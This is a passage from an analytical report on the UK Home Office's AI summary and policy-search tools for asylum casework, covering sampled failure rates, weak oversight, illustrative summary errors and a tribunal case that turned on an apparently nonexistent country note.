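The specialists may have flagged these 19 summaries for a second review without passing or failing them. That would explain how at least 11 summaries reached the second review without having failed. But if all 19 had gone there with the 45 failures, the second review would have covered 64 summaries, not 56. The other eight may still have been waiting when the Home Office answered the request, or the specialists may never have finished marking them.

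The gap could change the failure rates slightly. If the 19 are left out, 45 of 184 summaries failed the first marking, or 24 per cent. If eight summaries were still awaiting a second review and all eight later failed, the final failure rate would be 38 in 203, or 19 per cent instead of 15.

### What makes a summary fail?

The specialists score each summary on a form with five criteria. In September, the Home Office said that a summary fails if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for consistency, which measures how well its facts match the interview. Police detained the imaginary applicant in March for handing out leaflets, so a summary that dated her arrest to May should lose marks for consistency.

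A summary with an error might still pass. A summary can pass with a score of 3 for consistency, and if the scale runs to 5, as such scales often do, one with a few factual mistakes could score 3. The share of summaries with at least one error could therefore be higher than 22 per cent.

The specialists also score relevance, which is whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth points out that a bad relevance score cannot make a summary fail. A summary could describe the leaflets and the arrest correctly, leave out that police beat the applicant in custody, and still pass.

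A specialist who notices a serious omission could still fail the summary by deciding that it is not useful for orientation. But a summary that leaves out the beating might give the caseworker a good idea of what the claim is about, so another specialist could reasonably pass it. The omission matters because past harm can be strong evidence of future danger in an asylum claim. It makes little sense to score missing facts and then ignore the score when deciding whether the summary is good enough.

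According to EIN, ORG wrote in its October report that the exact procedure for failing a summary was unclear. The September explanation helps, but individual specialists still have to decide what counts as useful.

The results also show little about how serious the failures were. Bot Mutiny, relaying WIRED's account of ORG's findings, reports that the specialists often rejected summaries because of factual errors or misrepresentations. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the department can tell how many of the 45 had a mistake that could affect the decision, such as a wrong date of arrest, and how many were just badly organised.

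### Are the summaries worse than in the trial?

The specialists checked only 203 summaries, so the failure rates for all live summaries may differ by chance from those in the sample. If the specialists picked the summaries at random, the overall rate at first marking is probably between 17 and 28 per cent, and the rate after the second review between 11 and 20 per cent. These are 95 per cent confidence intervals, so if someone drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate.

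The trial figure is uncertain too. The Home Office logged 334 cases with the summary tool, and if the specialists screened about that many summaries, the interval around 9 per cent runs from roughly 6 to 13 per cent. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference between 9 and 22 per cent, but it could more plausibly explain the difference between 9 and 15 per cent. Even if the tool had been equally reliable in both periods, samples of this size would differ by that much about one time in 25.

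These calculations are valid only if the summaries were selected at random, and the Home Office has not explained how the specialists chose them. The sample would exaggerate the failure rate if they looked for long or confusing interviews, or for summaries that caseworkers had complained about, and would understate it if they mostly picked short, simple interviews.

The difference in marking rules is a bigger problem for the comparison. Norris told Parliament that specialists in the trial removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. The live rule is more lenient about missing information, because a summary cannot fail for a poor relevance score. If the specialists had applied the trial's rule to the live sample, they might have failed more than 45 summaries, which would strengthen ORG's case.

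But the live rule may be stricter in another respect. A specialist can now fail a summary that is accurate and complete but too muddled to be useful. The Home Office's description of the trial mentions only inaccurate or missing information, so specialists in the trial may have passed such summaries.

The summaries may also have come from different kinds of cases. The trial took place in two decision-making units, while the live tool is available to all asylum caseworkers. More complicated interviews could raise the failure rate even if the tool had not changed. The Home Office may also have changed the prompt or the model since 2024, in which case the two figures apply to different versions of the tool.

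EIN quotes ORG as calling the live failure rates "significantly higher" than the trial's. That is fair, but the numbers do not show that the tool itself has got worse. The Home Office can no longer offer the trial's 9 per cent as its best estimate, because between one in seven and more than one in five of the sampled summaries failed its own test.

### Did specialists check only 0.3 per cent of summaries?

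On its web page for the October report, the Open Rights Group says that specialists checked 0.3 per cent of "total generated summaries". But according to EIN, the full report bases this percentage on an estimated 70,000 cases rather than summaries. Illingworth reaches a similar figure from the Home Office's average of 17,515 cases a month, which makes 70,060 in four months. The 203 summaries checked are 0.29 per cent of that.

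Illingworth cites ORG's report for the monthly figure, and it is unclear what it counts. It is much higher than the official figures for the work that could involve an interview summary:

- **Decisions:** In the year to June 2026, 42,394 people received protection or other leave at the initial decision, as EIN reported, and 73,478 received a refusal, according to the Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*. Together that is about 9,700 people a month.
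- **All outcomes:** AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a guide to the UK asylum process from a database on European asylum systems, counts 160,077 outcomes in 2025. That is about 13,300 a month, even with withdrawn claims and administrative outcomes included.
- **New claims:** The Home Office's *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* puts the number of people who claimed asylum in the year to June 2026 at 85,891, or about 7,200 a month.
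- **Interviews:** The Home Office held 13,028 in September 2025, according to the immigration law website Free Movement.

ORG's estimate of 70,000 also looks too high compared with the number of cases awaiting an initial decision, which was 32,401 at the end of June 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (2026). If the estimate counted only claims at this stage, caseworkers would have had to process more than twice that number in four months. The 17,515 may include cases at other stages, such as appeals, or it may count a case once for each month that someone works on it.

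The estimate also covers too long a period. Norris told Parliament that the summary tool became operational on 27 April, so it was in live use for only about three months before the end of July. Three months of work gives a higher share on every available count:

| Basis for the estimate | Monthly number | Three-month total | 203 summaries as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORG's figure for cases | 17,515 | 52,545 | 0.4% |
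| Interviews in September 2025 | 13,028 | 39,084 | 0.5% |
| People receiving initial decisions, year to June 2026 | 9,656 | 28,968 | 0.7% |

None of these figures is a count of summaries. Some claims involve more than one interview, a caseworker may want a summary of an interview from last year, and some caseworkers may not use the tool at all. The number of decisions also includes partners and children on the same claim, so there are fewer cases than decisions. But the specialists checked at least 1 per cent of summaries only if the tool produced no more than about 20,000. The true share could easily be twice ORG's figure and still be very small.

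Checking only a small share of the summaries does not make the failure rates unreliable, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size. A sample of 203 would give almost the same margin of error whether the tool had produced 20,000 summaries or 70,000. But the share matters because the specialists cannot catch errors in summaries they never read. If the tool produced 30,000 summaries and 15 per cent were unusable, there would be 4,500 bad summaries, and the specialists would have found about 30.

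### Is there really "no quality assurance"?

Specialists marked a sample of live summaries, which contradicts ORG's claim that the summaries have no quality assurance. It also corrects Alsherif and Deen, who wrote in June that the only oversight mechanism was a feedback inbox, which the Home Office had set up after it deployed the policy search tool. The department did not publish the sampling results on its own initiative.

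ORG would have better evidence for saying that nobody checks the summaries before caseworkers use them. In April, an MP asked how the Home Office would prevent caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris did not describe any step that would stop a faulty summary. He cited caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence and the routine checks on interviews and decisions, which do not cover the summaries.

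The Home Office also seems to have launched the summary tool before finishing its plans to monitor it. On the day the tool became operational, Norris said that the approach to evaluation and feedback "is being set out". The department already knew from its trial that some summaries would be faulty, so it had good reason to finish those plans before launch.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an inbox, but according to Illingworth it received only seven reports in four months. The specialists failed more than six times as many summaries in their small sample. Either caseworkers miss most faults or they don't report them, so the low number of reports is not evidence that the tool works well.

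Sampling assures quality only if someone acts on a bad result. After 45 of the 203 sampled summaries failed, the Home Office could have rewritten the prompt, added references to the transcript or gone back to screening every summary. There is no public sign that it did any of these.

### When will the Home Office publish more?

Bot Mutiny reports that the Home Office told WIRED it regularly checks how well the tools work. The sampling supports this, at least for the summary tool. The department's promise of new evaluations is harder to assess because the department gave no date. In April, Norris had said only that its Analysis and Insight team planned further evaluations of the summary tool "in due course".

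It is also unclear whether the new evaluations will include the sampling results. The trial's evaluation discussed the faulty summaries only briefly, and if the new ones do the same, they could leave the main questions about the 22 per cent unanswered.

The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit. Illingworth quotes its explanation that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is a weak reason to put one off when caseworkers throughout the asylum system can already use the summaries on real claims. The department has a point that results can go out of date quickly while it is still changing the tool, but the same is true of its own evaluations.

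### What would happen if the model changed?

OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny. This may not affect the Home Office, because its tools probably use GPT-4o, and Bot Mutiny mentions no retirement date for that model. The Home Office also gets its model through Microsoft, which sets its own dates for withdrawing models from Azure.

If the Home Office switches models, the results from the 203 summaries will no longer apply to the live tool. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes, because language models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. But the department presumably wrote and tested its prompt with an older model, and another model may respond differently to the same instructions. For example, it might produce shorter summaries with fewer factual errors but more omissions. Under the current marking rule, the failure rate could then fall even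 though more summaries left out something important.

The department could check this before switching by running the 203 interviews it has sampled through the new model, then having specialists mark the old and new summaries without knowing which model produced them. The specialists would need to count missing facts as well as wrong ones. A better model would help future applicants, but it would not correct summaries that caseworkers have already used. It is unclear whether anyone has re-examined the claims behind the 45 failures.

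## What can go wrong in an AI summary of an interview, and would a caseworker notice?

The Home Office has not published any real errors from its summary tool, even in anonymised form. But language models tend to make certain kinds of mistakes when they summarise, and some would be much harder for a caseworker to notice than others.

### Five errors in four sentences

Suppose the imaginary applicant gives the following account at her substantive interview. The extract is invented, and it leaves out the interviewer's questions.

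> They took me in March 2021, around the tenth I think. I was giving out leaflets at the market. They kept me two nights and one of them beat me with a belt. My uncle paid and they let me go. In May some men came to my parents' house asking for me. My mother thinks they were police, but they had no uniforms. I left in June. I came to Britain because my cousin is here and I don't know anyone anywhere else.

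Her caseworker then receives this summary, which is also invented:

> The claimant travelled to the UK to join her cousin. She left her country in June 2021, after police arrested her in May for distributing leaflets. Police held her for two nights and released her without charge. Officers later visited her parents' home.

It reads smoothly, but it contains five errors:

| Error | In the transcript | In the summary |
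|---|---|---|
| Changed emphasis | She fled, and chose Britain because of her cousin | Her cousin is the reason for the journey |
| Merged events | An arrest in March and a visit in May | An arrest in May |
| Omission | An officer beat her with a belt | No mention of a beating |
| Invented detail | Her uncle paid for her release | Police released her without charge |
| Lost hedge | Her mother thinks the visitors were police | The visitors were police |

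Language models are prone to inventing details like this one because they generate likely words. The phrase "released without charge" is common in accounts of short detentions, so a model can add it to a summary even though the applicant never said it, and a caseworker would have no reason to find it odd.

The problem with the summary's first sentence might come from the prompt. If the Home Office asks the model for the claimant's reason for coming to the UK, her cousin is a correct answer, but it makes her sound as if she moved to be near family. Johari (2026) argues that a generative model reconstructs testimony, and that the prompt's framing, the model's training data and the simplification of a complex story all help shape the new text.

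An essay from the German foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung warns that a polished summary can lose the particulars that prove a claim, and that its coherence tempts readers to trust it. In the invented interview, the applicant's "I think" and her mention of the missing uniforms make her sound like a person remembering real events, but the summary leaves out both. Summarising could also help an applicant, since a model might make a confused and doubtful account more convincing by tidying it up.

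### How these errors could lead to a refusal

The caseworker also has the applicant's screening record and written statement, both of which date the arrest to March. In her statement, the applicant describes the beating and calls the men who came to the house strangers.

When her evidence is compared with the summary, she seems to have changed the date of her arrest by two months and left out the beating when an official asked her about her detention in person. She now calls the strangers police officers, which looks like exaggeration. If the police released her without charge, perhaps they had lost interest in her, which would make persecution on her return less likely.

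The caseworker finds the applicant's account inconsistent and refuses her claim because the summary contradicts her earlier evidence. What she said at the interview matched that evidence on every point.

Home Office policy requires interviewers to give applicants a chance to explain contradictions, but there were none to explain at this interview. If the caseworker doesn't write to the applicant about the apparent contradictions in the summary before deciding, she will first learn of them from the refusal letter. She could then use the transcript to correct the error on appeal.

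A caseworker who opened the transcript would also find the wrong date quickly. Refusal letters often cite an applicant's answers by question number, but the summaries in the trial didn't include these numbers. A caseworker who cited answers this way would have to look up the one about the arrest in the transcript, where they would see "March".

The missing beating is harder to catch because, as Illingworth points out, nobody can see an omission without already knowing what should be there. The applicant knows about the beating, but she never sees the summary. The caseworker would have to read or search the whole interview to confirm that she never mentioned it, and without the written statement, they would have no reason to look.

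Some errors will favour applicants. A summary might leave out a real contradiction, and the caseworker might then grant a claim they would otherwise have questioned. These errors are less likely to be discovered, because an applicant has no reason to appeal against a grant.

### What researchers have found about AI summaries

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied an error similar to losing a hedge, in which a summary states a broader conclusion than the original. For example, a result about the patients in one trial becomes a claim about patients in general. They had ten language models summarise scientific texts and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals.

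Even when Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy, most of the models broadened the findings. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people.

GPT-4o is probably the model behind the Home Office's tool, so the result is relevant. But an asylum interview is very different from a scientific paper, so the study's percentages can't be applied to interview summaries. The study still makes it risky to assume that the Home Office could solve the problem by telling the model to be accurate.

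Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for changes of emphasis. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the person's sex swapped. Several models then summarised both versions. Because the records were otherwise the same, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

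Gemma, a model from Google, produced summaries of men that contained more about physical and mental health problems and used more direct language than its summaries of women, which more often played down their needs. Rickman found no differences between the sexes in summaries by Meta's Llama 3. This kind of bias therefore depends on the model, and neither result shows how GPT-4o would summarise a woman's account of a beating.

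The Home Office could find out by running the same test on its own transcripts. The test would work for many political claims, such as the one about the leaflets, but not for claims that depend on the applicant's sex, such as a fear of forced marriage. Testing for bias by nationality would be harder. If someone changed "Iran" to "Eritrea" throughout a transcript, the towns, parties and police forces would no longer make sense.

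Both studies used texts that began in English. Most asylum testimony reaches the model through an interpreter, which can introduce other errors. Persian, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an interpreter may slip between them mid-answer, and a model might then describe one police officer as two people. An Iranian applicant may also give dates in the Iranian calendar, where each month overlaps two Gregorian months. A summary that picks one of the two could contradict another document.

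### Does it help that humans decide?

The Home Office's main defence is that trained caseworkers make the decisions. According to Bot Mutiny, its spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help them with "navigating interview records and policy information". In April, Norris told Parliament that the department had designed the summary tool with the "Human in the Loop" principle in mind, so caseworkers could not use it to decide a claim.

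That is true insofar as the tool produces a summary, not a verdict. It answers the worry that a computer might refuse someone asylum by itself. But in the imaginary applicant's case, a caseworker weighed the evidence and refused the claim, and some of that evidence was wrong. The defence therefore depends on whether caseworkers notice bad summaries.

People often trust a machine's output more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow a computer's wrong suggestion, or overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it.

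*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that tested for this bias in 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half had access to error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

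The doctors given error-free advice averaged 85 per cent, and those given flawed advice averaged 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups were free to ignore the advice, and all had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. So training does not reliably protect even experts in the subject from a plausible mistake.

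Other experiments are more favourable to the Home Office. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed advice more closely when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a human expert. But the civil servants were tested soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them warier. The participants could also have trusted both the algorithm and the human expert too much.

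In all these experiments, people received advice about what to conclude. A summary makes no recommendation, so caseworkers might be less likely to defer to it. But they might also be less suspicious of it, because it looks like a neutral account of the facts. Checking a summary is also much more work than checking advice, since the evidence may run to 50 pages. These experiments don't establish how asylum caseworkers behave, but the Pakistani trial is a good reason not to assume that trained people will catch the errors.

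### The caseworkers' training and targets

Tuckett published a survey of caseworkers from July 2025, before the summary tool's roll-out. Among the 252 who answered these questions:

- 84 per cent said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2 per cent said quality. Most of the others said both.
- 86 per cent disagreed that their targets were at the right level.
- 60 per cent disagreed that their training had equipped them to write refusal decisions effectively.
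- 44 per cent had received no mentoring.

Unhappy caseworkers may have been more likely to respond, so the whole workforce may be less negative than those who did. Senior managers told inspectors that quality and quantity mattered equally, but the Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025 while none of its main adult units was meeting its quality target. A caseworker who spends an extra half-hour comparing a summary with a transcript falls behind on the productivity target, and may find nothing wrong.

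Caseworkers don't always follow instructions on using AI. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used AI applications such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, although the department did not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had addressed these cases.

The same inspection shows that caseworkers also make mistakes without AI. Inspectors examined 102 case files on decisions from January 2024 to June 2025 and found problems including poor recording and assessment of relevant facts. Caseworkers must have made nearly all of those decisions without an AI summary, because the tool was then only in a small trial. A good summary might have helped a caseworker notice a fact they would otherwise have missed.

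### Can a caseworker save time and still read everything?

Ministers say that the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read all the evidence. Illingworth argues that these claims conflict, because the Home Office measured the saving in minutes spent reviewing the transcript. In Illingworth's view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

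That is an overstatement. The Home Office told Tuckett's inspectors that interviews lasted two hours and one minute on average in the six months to November 2025. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, and an interpreter repeats everything in the other language, so a two-hour interview should produce at most about 9,000 words of English. An adult reading 240 words a minute would finish that in under 40 minutes.

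In the trial, caseworkers with a summary spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, which was enough time to read every word once if the interviews were of similar length. Caseworkers without a summary spent about 72 minutes, almost enough to read it twice. The summary may therefore have replaced some rereading and note-taking, and the Home Office's two claims can both be true.

This is only a rough estimate of what caseworkers had time to do, not of what they did. A caseworker who rereads an interview might check whether the arrest really was in March, or notice an answer that seemed unimportant the first time. If the summary replaces rereading, a caseworker can follow the rule to read everything and still be less likely to catch a mistake.

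The best reply to the critics is that a summary can help caseworkers read the interview transcript. A caseworker who already knows that the claim is about an arrest over leaflets can focus on the answers that matter, instead of spending the first 20 pages working out what the case is about. A summary would also be a useful reminder for a caseworker who conducted the interview and is about to write the decision.

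In the inspectors' survey, 73 per cent of caseworkers said they always or often applied the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. Caseworkers who do both have a better chance than anyone else in the department of noticing a mistake, since they may remember the applicant describing the belt.

But that protection depends on the interviewer still being there. Caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42 per cent between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months. When a caseworker leaves before deciding a claim, a colleague who never met the applicant takes over. A summary helps that colleague most, but they are also the least likely to notice its errors.

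The order of reading may matter too. If caseworkers read the summary first, they may go through the transcript expecting to find an arrest in May. If they read the transcript first and use the summary later as a refresher, they are more likely to notice the wrong date. The Home Office could require caseworkers to read the transcript first without changing the software, though those new to a case would no longer have an outline to start from.

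### Another government tool cites its sources

References to the transcript would make checking much quicker, but there is no public sign that the live tool has them.

*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a tool at another public body, the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults. The tool summarises the evidence in a referral and includes a citation for each point to the document it came from. About 16 caseworkers use it for some 1,200 cases a month.

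With citations like these, the imaginary applicant's caseworker could click on "arrested her in May" and see the answer where she said March. Clicking on "released without charge" would lead to an answer about her uncle paying, or to nothing. The caseworker could check four sentences in a couple of minutes without searching the interview.

The barring service also runs automated checks on whether the model's statements follow from the evidence. It has published a list of the tool's risks, including that caseworkers "may place undue reliance" on the summaries. The service's remedies include training, guidance and mandatory review of the source documents. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less.

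Citations don't solve the problem of omissions, because every sentence in a summary could have a correct reference and the summary could still leave out the beating. The software could help by showing which answers the summary did not draw on, but the caseworker would still need to read them.

### Would the department's own checks reveal the problem?

The monthly quality check does not cover the AI summaries, so a reviewer who finds a wrong date in a decision could mark the caseworker down without checking whether the error came from the summary. The department could then blame the caseworker for a fault in its tool and leave the tool unchanged.

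Most decisions never reach a reviewer. Tuckett reports that the Home Office has cut its target for routine sampling from 3.5 per cent to 2 per cent of decisions.

Caseworkers can therefore report a bad summary only through the feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if they used only 5,000 summaries in that time, and 15 per cent were unusable, they reported about one bad summary in a hundred.

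Illingworth is right that voluntary channels of this kind always under-report, so the seven emails can't show how many errors caseworkers noticed. A caseworker who spots a wrong date may use the right one without reporting the error, particularly if they have a target to meet.

The Home Office could get better evidence by asking caseworkers, each time they decide a claim using a summary, whether the summary matched the transcript. For cases that specialists had also marked, it could compare the two sets of answers to see how many of the faults the caseworkers had caught.

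## How reliable is the tool that searches country policy?

A caseworker who accepts an applicant's account of the past must still judge what would happen if the applicant returned home. The Home Office introduced the policy search tool to help with that judgement but has never published an error rate for the tool's answers. Most caseworkers who answered the trial survey trusted the answers. Inspectors reported that the tool's reliability varied in 2025, and by August 2026 the Home Office had stopped testing it.

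### What the tool searches

The main sources are the country policy and information notes. A typical note covers one kind of claim from one country, such as claims by supporters of an opposition party. It contains evidence from groups such as human rights organisations, news outlets and other governments, and the Home Office's advice on who is likely to be at risk.

If no note answers a caseworker's question, such as whether police in a particular town have arrested party members, the caseworker can send the question to the department's country specialists, who write a response. The Home Office calls these questions Country of Origin Information Requests.

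It isn't clear whether the live tool searches these responses. The Home Office said the trial version did, but Norris mentioned only the notes when describing the tool to Parliament in April 2026. In its January paper, Open Rights Group listed the notes and "other guidance" without saying what that guidance was. If Norris's description is complete, the tool doesn't search the documents most likely to help with an unusual claim.

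### How an answer can go wrong

Suppose the note on the imaginary applicant's country contains this invented advice:

> Party leaders and organisers are likely to be at risk, but ordinary supporters, including people who hand out leaflets, generally are not. Someone the police have already detained for political activity may be at risk even without a formal role.

The second paragraph describes the applicant, but the tool replies that people who hand out leaflets are generally not at risk. The caseworker could easily refuse her claim on that basis.

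The problem may be the caseworker's question. If it asked about people who hand out leaflets and didn't mention the detention, nothing in it would have directed the software to the exception.

The search can also fail when the question is good. The second paragraph mentions neither the party nor leaflets, so if the software has stored it as a separate passage, the search may not rank it as similar enough to the question to pass it to the language model. The model's answer would then be accurate but leave out half the advice.

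In the same way, the search can rank a newer document below an older one. For example, police may have begun arresting people with leaflets after an election last month, and the country specialists may have recorded this in a response to another caseworker. Closeness in meaning doesn't depend on date, so the old note may still rank higher unless the designers made the search favour recent documents. If nobody has added the response to the tool's collection, the search can't find it. The Home Office does not explain in its evaluation how it keeps the collection up to date.

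The model can also misstate what the search finds. It might drop the exception, or turn "may be at risk" into "is at risk", which would help the applicant. It could also combine a sentence about the capital with one about a border region and produce a claim that is true of neither. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, does describe combining sources as an advantage of GOV.UK Chat, a public assistant that answers questions from government guidance, whereas ordinary search only helps people find individual pages.

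References help the caseworker catch these mistakes, but a reply may have none or may cite a document that doesn't exist. In July a judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman's claim, according to Bot Mutiny, though nobody has tied that case to this tool. An invented document is easy to spot because the caseworker can't open it. A real reference to the first paragraph of the imaginary note would be more misleading, because it would seem to confirm the wrong answer unless the caseworker read on.

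Limiting the tool to official documents reduces these risks. The Cabinet Office makes a similar point about Assist, a tool for government communicators that can consult an authoritative collection before replying. But some risk remains. GOV.UK Chat uses only GOV.UK guidance, and *About GOV.UK Chat* still warns users that AI tools can hallucinate and that they should double-check the answers.

Users in the asylum trial did not get enough information and references for nearly one in five queries. They probably wouldn't notice if a document was missing, although they would notice a missing reference.

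### "Summaries of summaries"

ORG also objects to the documents the tool relies on. It calls the tool's answers "summaries of summaries", and argued in January that the Home Office is slow to update the notes. It added that a tool drawing almost entirely on the department's own documents will amplify their biases and serve people badly if their circumstances don't fit a common pattern.

Each round of summarising can lose information. A human rights group might report that police beat eleven activists in two named towns. The Home Office might write in its note that police have sometimes mistreated activists, and the AI reply might be that mistreatment is not widespread. Neither summary contains an obvious mistake, but an applicant from one of those towns has lost her best evidence.

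One reply is that caseworkers already relied on these notes and searched them by hand, so outdated notes were a problem before the tool. People also miss things, particularly new caseworkers, who may not know which note to open. If the tool leads them to the right one, applicants benefit too. Most of ORG's objection is to the notes, and banning the tool would not improve them.

The tool could make weaknesses in the country policy notes harder to see. Someone who opens a note can check its date and the evidence behind the advice, but a short reply from the tool may show neither. Trial users also reported "a reduced need to seek extra input", which the Home Office counted as a benefit. That is fine if they had been asking colleagues where to find a note. But if they stopped sending the country specialists questions that the notes don't answer, the specialists would write fewer new responses.

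The Home Office writes the advice, as ORG points out, and chooses the evidence for it, but outsiders review some of the results. EIN reports that the chief inspector convenes an Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, which commissions experts to examine notes and responses. One such review, of material on Afghanistan and Colombia, led to a 158-page inspection report.

That group reviews the source documents, so it could approve a note that the tool then misstates. Alsherif and Deen want the group to consider the use of AI for country summaries as well. This is sensible because the chief inspector's legal remit already includes the country information the Home Office compiles for its officials.

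### How has the Home Office checked the tool?

Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the tool had gone through user acceptance testing and that caseworkers were trained before its release. In user acceptance testing, the people who will use the software try it out to see whether it does what they need. It can show that a tool is convenient and works as intended, but it is less likely to reveal that an answer left out an exception, unless the testers already know what the answer should be.

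After the tool's release, Home Office specialists tested it with the country policy team. This was a better check because that team knows the notes well enough to recognise a missing exception. The department has not published the results. On 28 April Norris said the testing was continuing, but Turley confirmed in August that it had stopped, according to EIN.

The Home Office would need to keep testing this tool even if it did well at first, because the tool depends on documents that the department keeps replacing. A question that produced a good answer in April could produce a bad one in October.

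Two weaker safeguards remain. Caseworkers can report errors to an inbox, and Norris says the department logs every question for auditing, but does not say whether it also logs the replies. If it doesn't, an auditor would have to ask each question again and might get a different answer from the one the caseworker read.

The MP who asked about accuracy also asked how the department monitors the political neutrality of the information the tools use. Norris did not address that question, which is similar to ORG's concern about relying on the department's own documents.

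The most important safeguard is that caseworkers are supposed to open the full note. In the imaginary case, reading one more paragraph would have been enough. But the tool saved 37 minutes per case in the trial, and some of that saving may have come from caseworkers reading less. The Home Office has not published figures on how often they open the notes now.

### What did the chief inspector find?

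The borders inspectorate found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of Asylum Policy Search "were varied". The finding appears in Tuckett's report on asylum casework, published in June 2026 after an inspection between June and December 2025. The inspectorate repeated it to WIRED in October 2026, and Bot Mutiny relays the quotation without naming the tool.

Tuckett gives the tool only one sentence, with no example of an unreliable answer and no count of errors. In the next sentence, managers blame a "lack of awareness" on a clash with the roll-out of Microsoft's Copilot, so some of the variation may have been in whether staff knew about the tool. The inspectors could not settle this from their case files, which covered decisions made up to 30 June 2025, just before the tool became available to all caseworkers.

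The inspectors' survey adds a little. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the questions about AI, 95 had used the policy search tool. The inspectors also asked whether the AI tools they had used provided accurate and relevant information:

| Response | Caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 72 |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 45 |
| Disagreed or strongly disagreed | 21 |
| Not applicable | 114 |

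Only about half of the 138 who gave an opinion agreed, compared with the 79 per cent of trial users who were confident in the tool's accuracy. But the inspectors asked about AI tools in general, and 38 caseworkers had used others. At least 28 of the 138 had also said they had not used any AI tool. The survey is a reason to doubt that caseworkers were as enthusiastic as the trial suggested, but it does not measure the policy search tool's accuracy.

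Open Rights Group states on its web page for the October report that no independent inspection of these tools has taken place. This is fair if it means an inspection devoted to them, since Tuckett's team was examining the quality of casework and did not report testing any answers. But an independent inspector had publicly questioned one tool's reliability four months earlier, which strengthens ORG's case for a full inspection.

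### Why the missing error rate matters

When an MP asked in April 2026 about error rates, Norris gave no figure for the policy search tool, although every caseworker had been able to use it for nine months. Either the specialists who tested it had not counted the errors, or the department chose not to give the figure.

The Home Office is asking caseworkers to rely on the policy search tool without showing how often it is wrong. The tool isn't necessarily inaccurate, and it may well be more reliable than the summary tool because it works from edited documents and gives references. According to EIN, ORG considers the situation worse for policy search. ORG is right about the checks, but nobody outside the department can say which tool makes more mistakes.

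An error about a country can also affect more claims than an error in an interview summary, which affects only one, because many caseworkers may ask about the same opposition party and get the same wrong answer. The tool could therefore have a low average error rate and still make a serious mistake that affects most applicants from one country.

A sound test would start with a random sample of the questions that caseworkers really asked. Country specialists would find the relevant passages and write their own answers before seeing the tool's. They would then check:

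- whether the search found every passage it needed, including the most recent;
- whether those passages support each statement in the reply;
- whether the reply left out anything that could change the decision;
- whether the references lead to the right place;
- whether the tool produced an answer when the documents contained none.

Other caseworkers should answer the same questions by hand, so that their error rate can be compared with the tool's. If the tool gets 5 per cent wrong, it is an improvement only if caseworkers get more than 5 per cent wrong.

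The sample would have to be fairly large to rule out rare but serious errors. If specialists checked 300 random answers and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They would also need extra questions about countries that seldom come up. Once the specialists had written reference answers, the department could reuse the questions whenever it changed the model, and update the reference answers when it replaced a policy note.

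## Did the Home Office refuse a claim on the strength of a document AI invented?

The Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim, citing a country policy note that seems never to have existed. A judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal on points of law, reached that conclusion about the note on 14 July 2026. The judge suspected that AI had invented it, but this remains unproven, and nobody has publicly traced the reference to either of the Home Office's asylum tools.

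Public knowledge of the ruling comes from a Guardian article and other outlets' accounts of it. In early September, the barrister Lee (2026) listed the case in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* as a newspaper report because Lee had not found the judgment.

### The missing note

The woman fled Morocco with her child. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, she described a forced marriage in childhood, rape and years of severe violence. She feared that her husband, whom she called a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. Because the danger came from her husband rather than the government, her claim depended heavily on whether the Moroccan authorities would protect her. The Home Office decided that they would, and its refusal letter cited as evidence a country policy and information note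 (CPIN) dated July 2021.

She appealed, but according to Said A.'s Dutch-language news report, *Londen weigert asiel Marokkaanse vrouw op basis van spookrapport*, the first judge adopted the reference and dismissed her appeal. When the case reached the Upper Tribunal, nobody could find the note in the public archive, and the Home Office's country policy and information team could not confirm that it existed.

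The team's answer is strong evidence that the note was not real. According to the Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use (accessible)*, this team drafts the CPINs and the department publishes them on GOV.UK, where judges and applicants can read them. The team should therefore have had some record of the note if it were real, and the first judge could have looked for it online but apparently did not.

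### The note the Home Office produced instead

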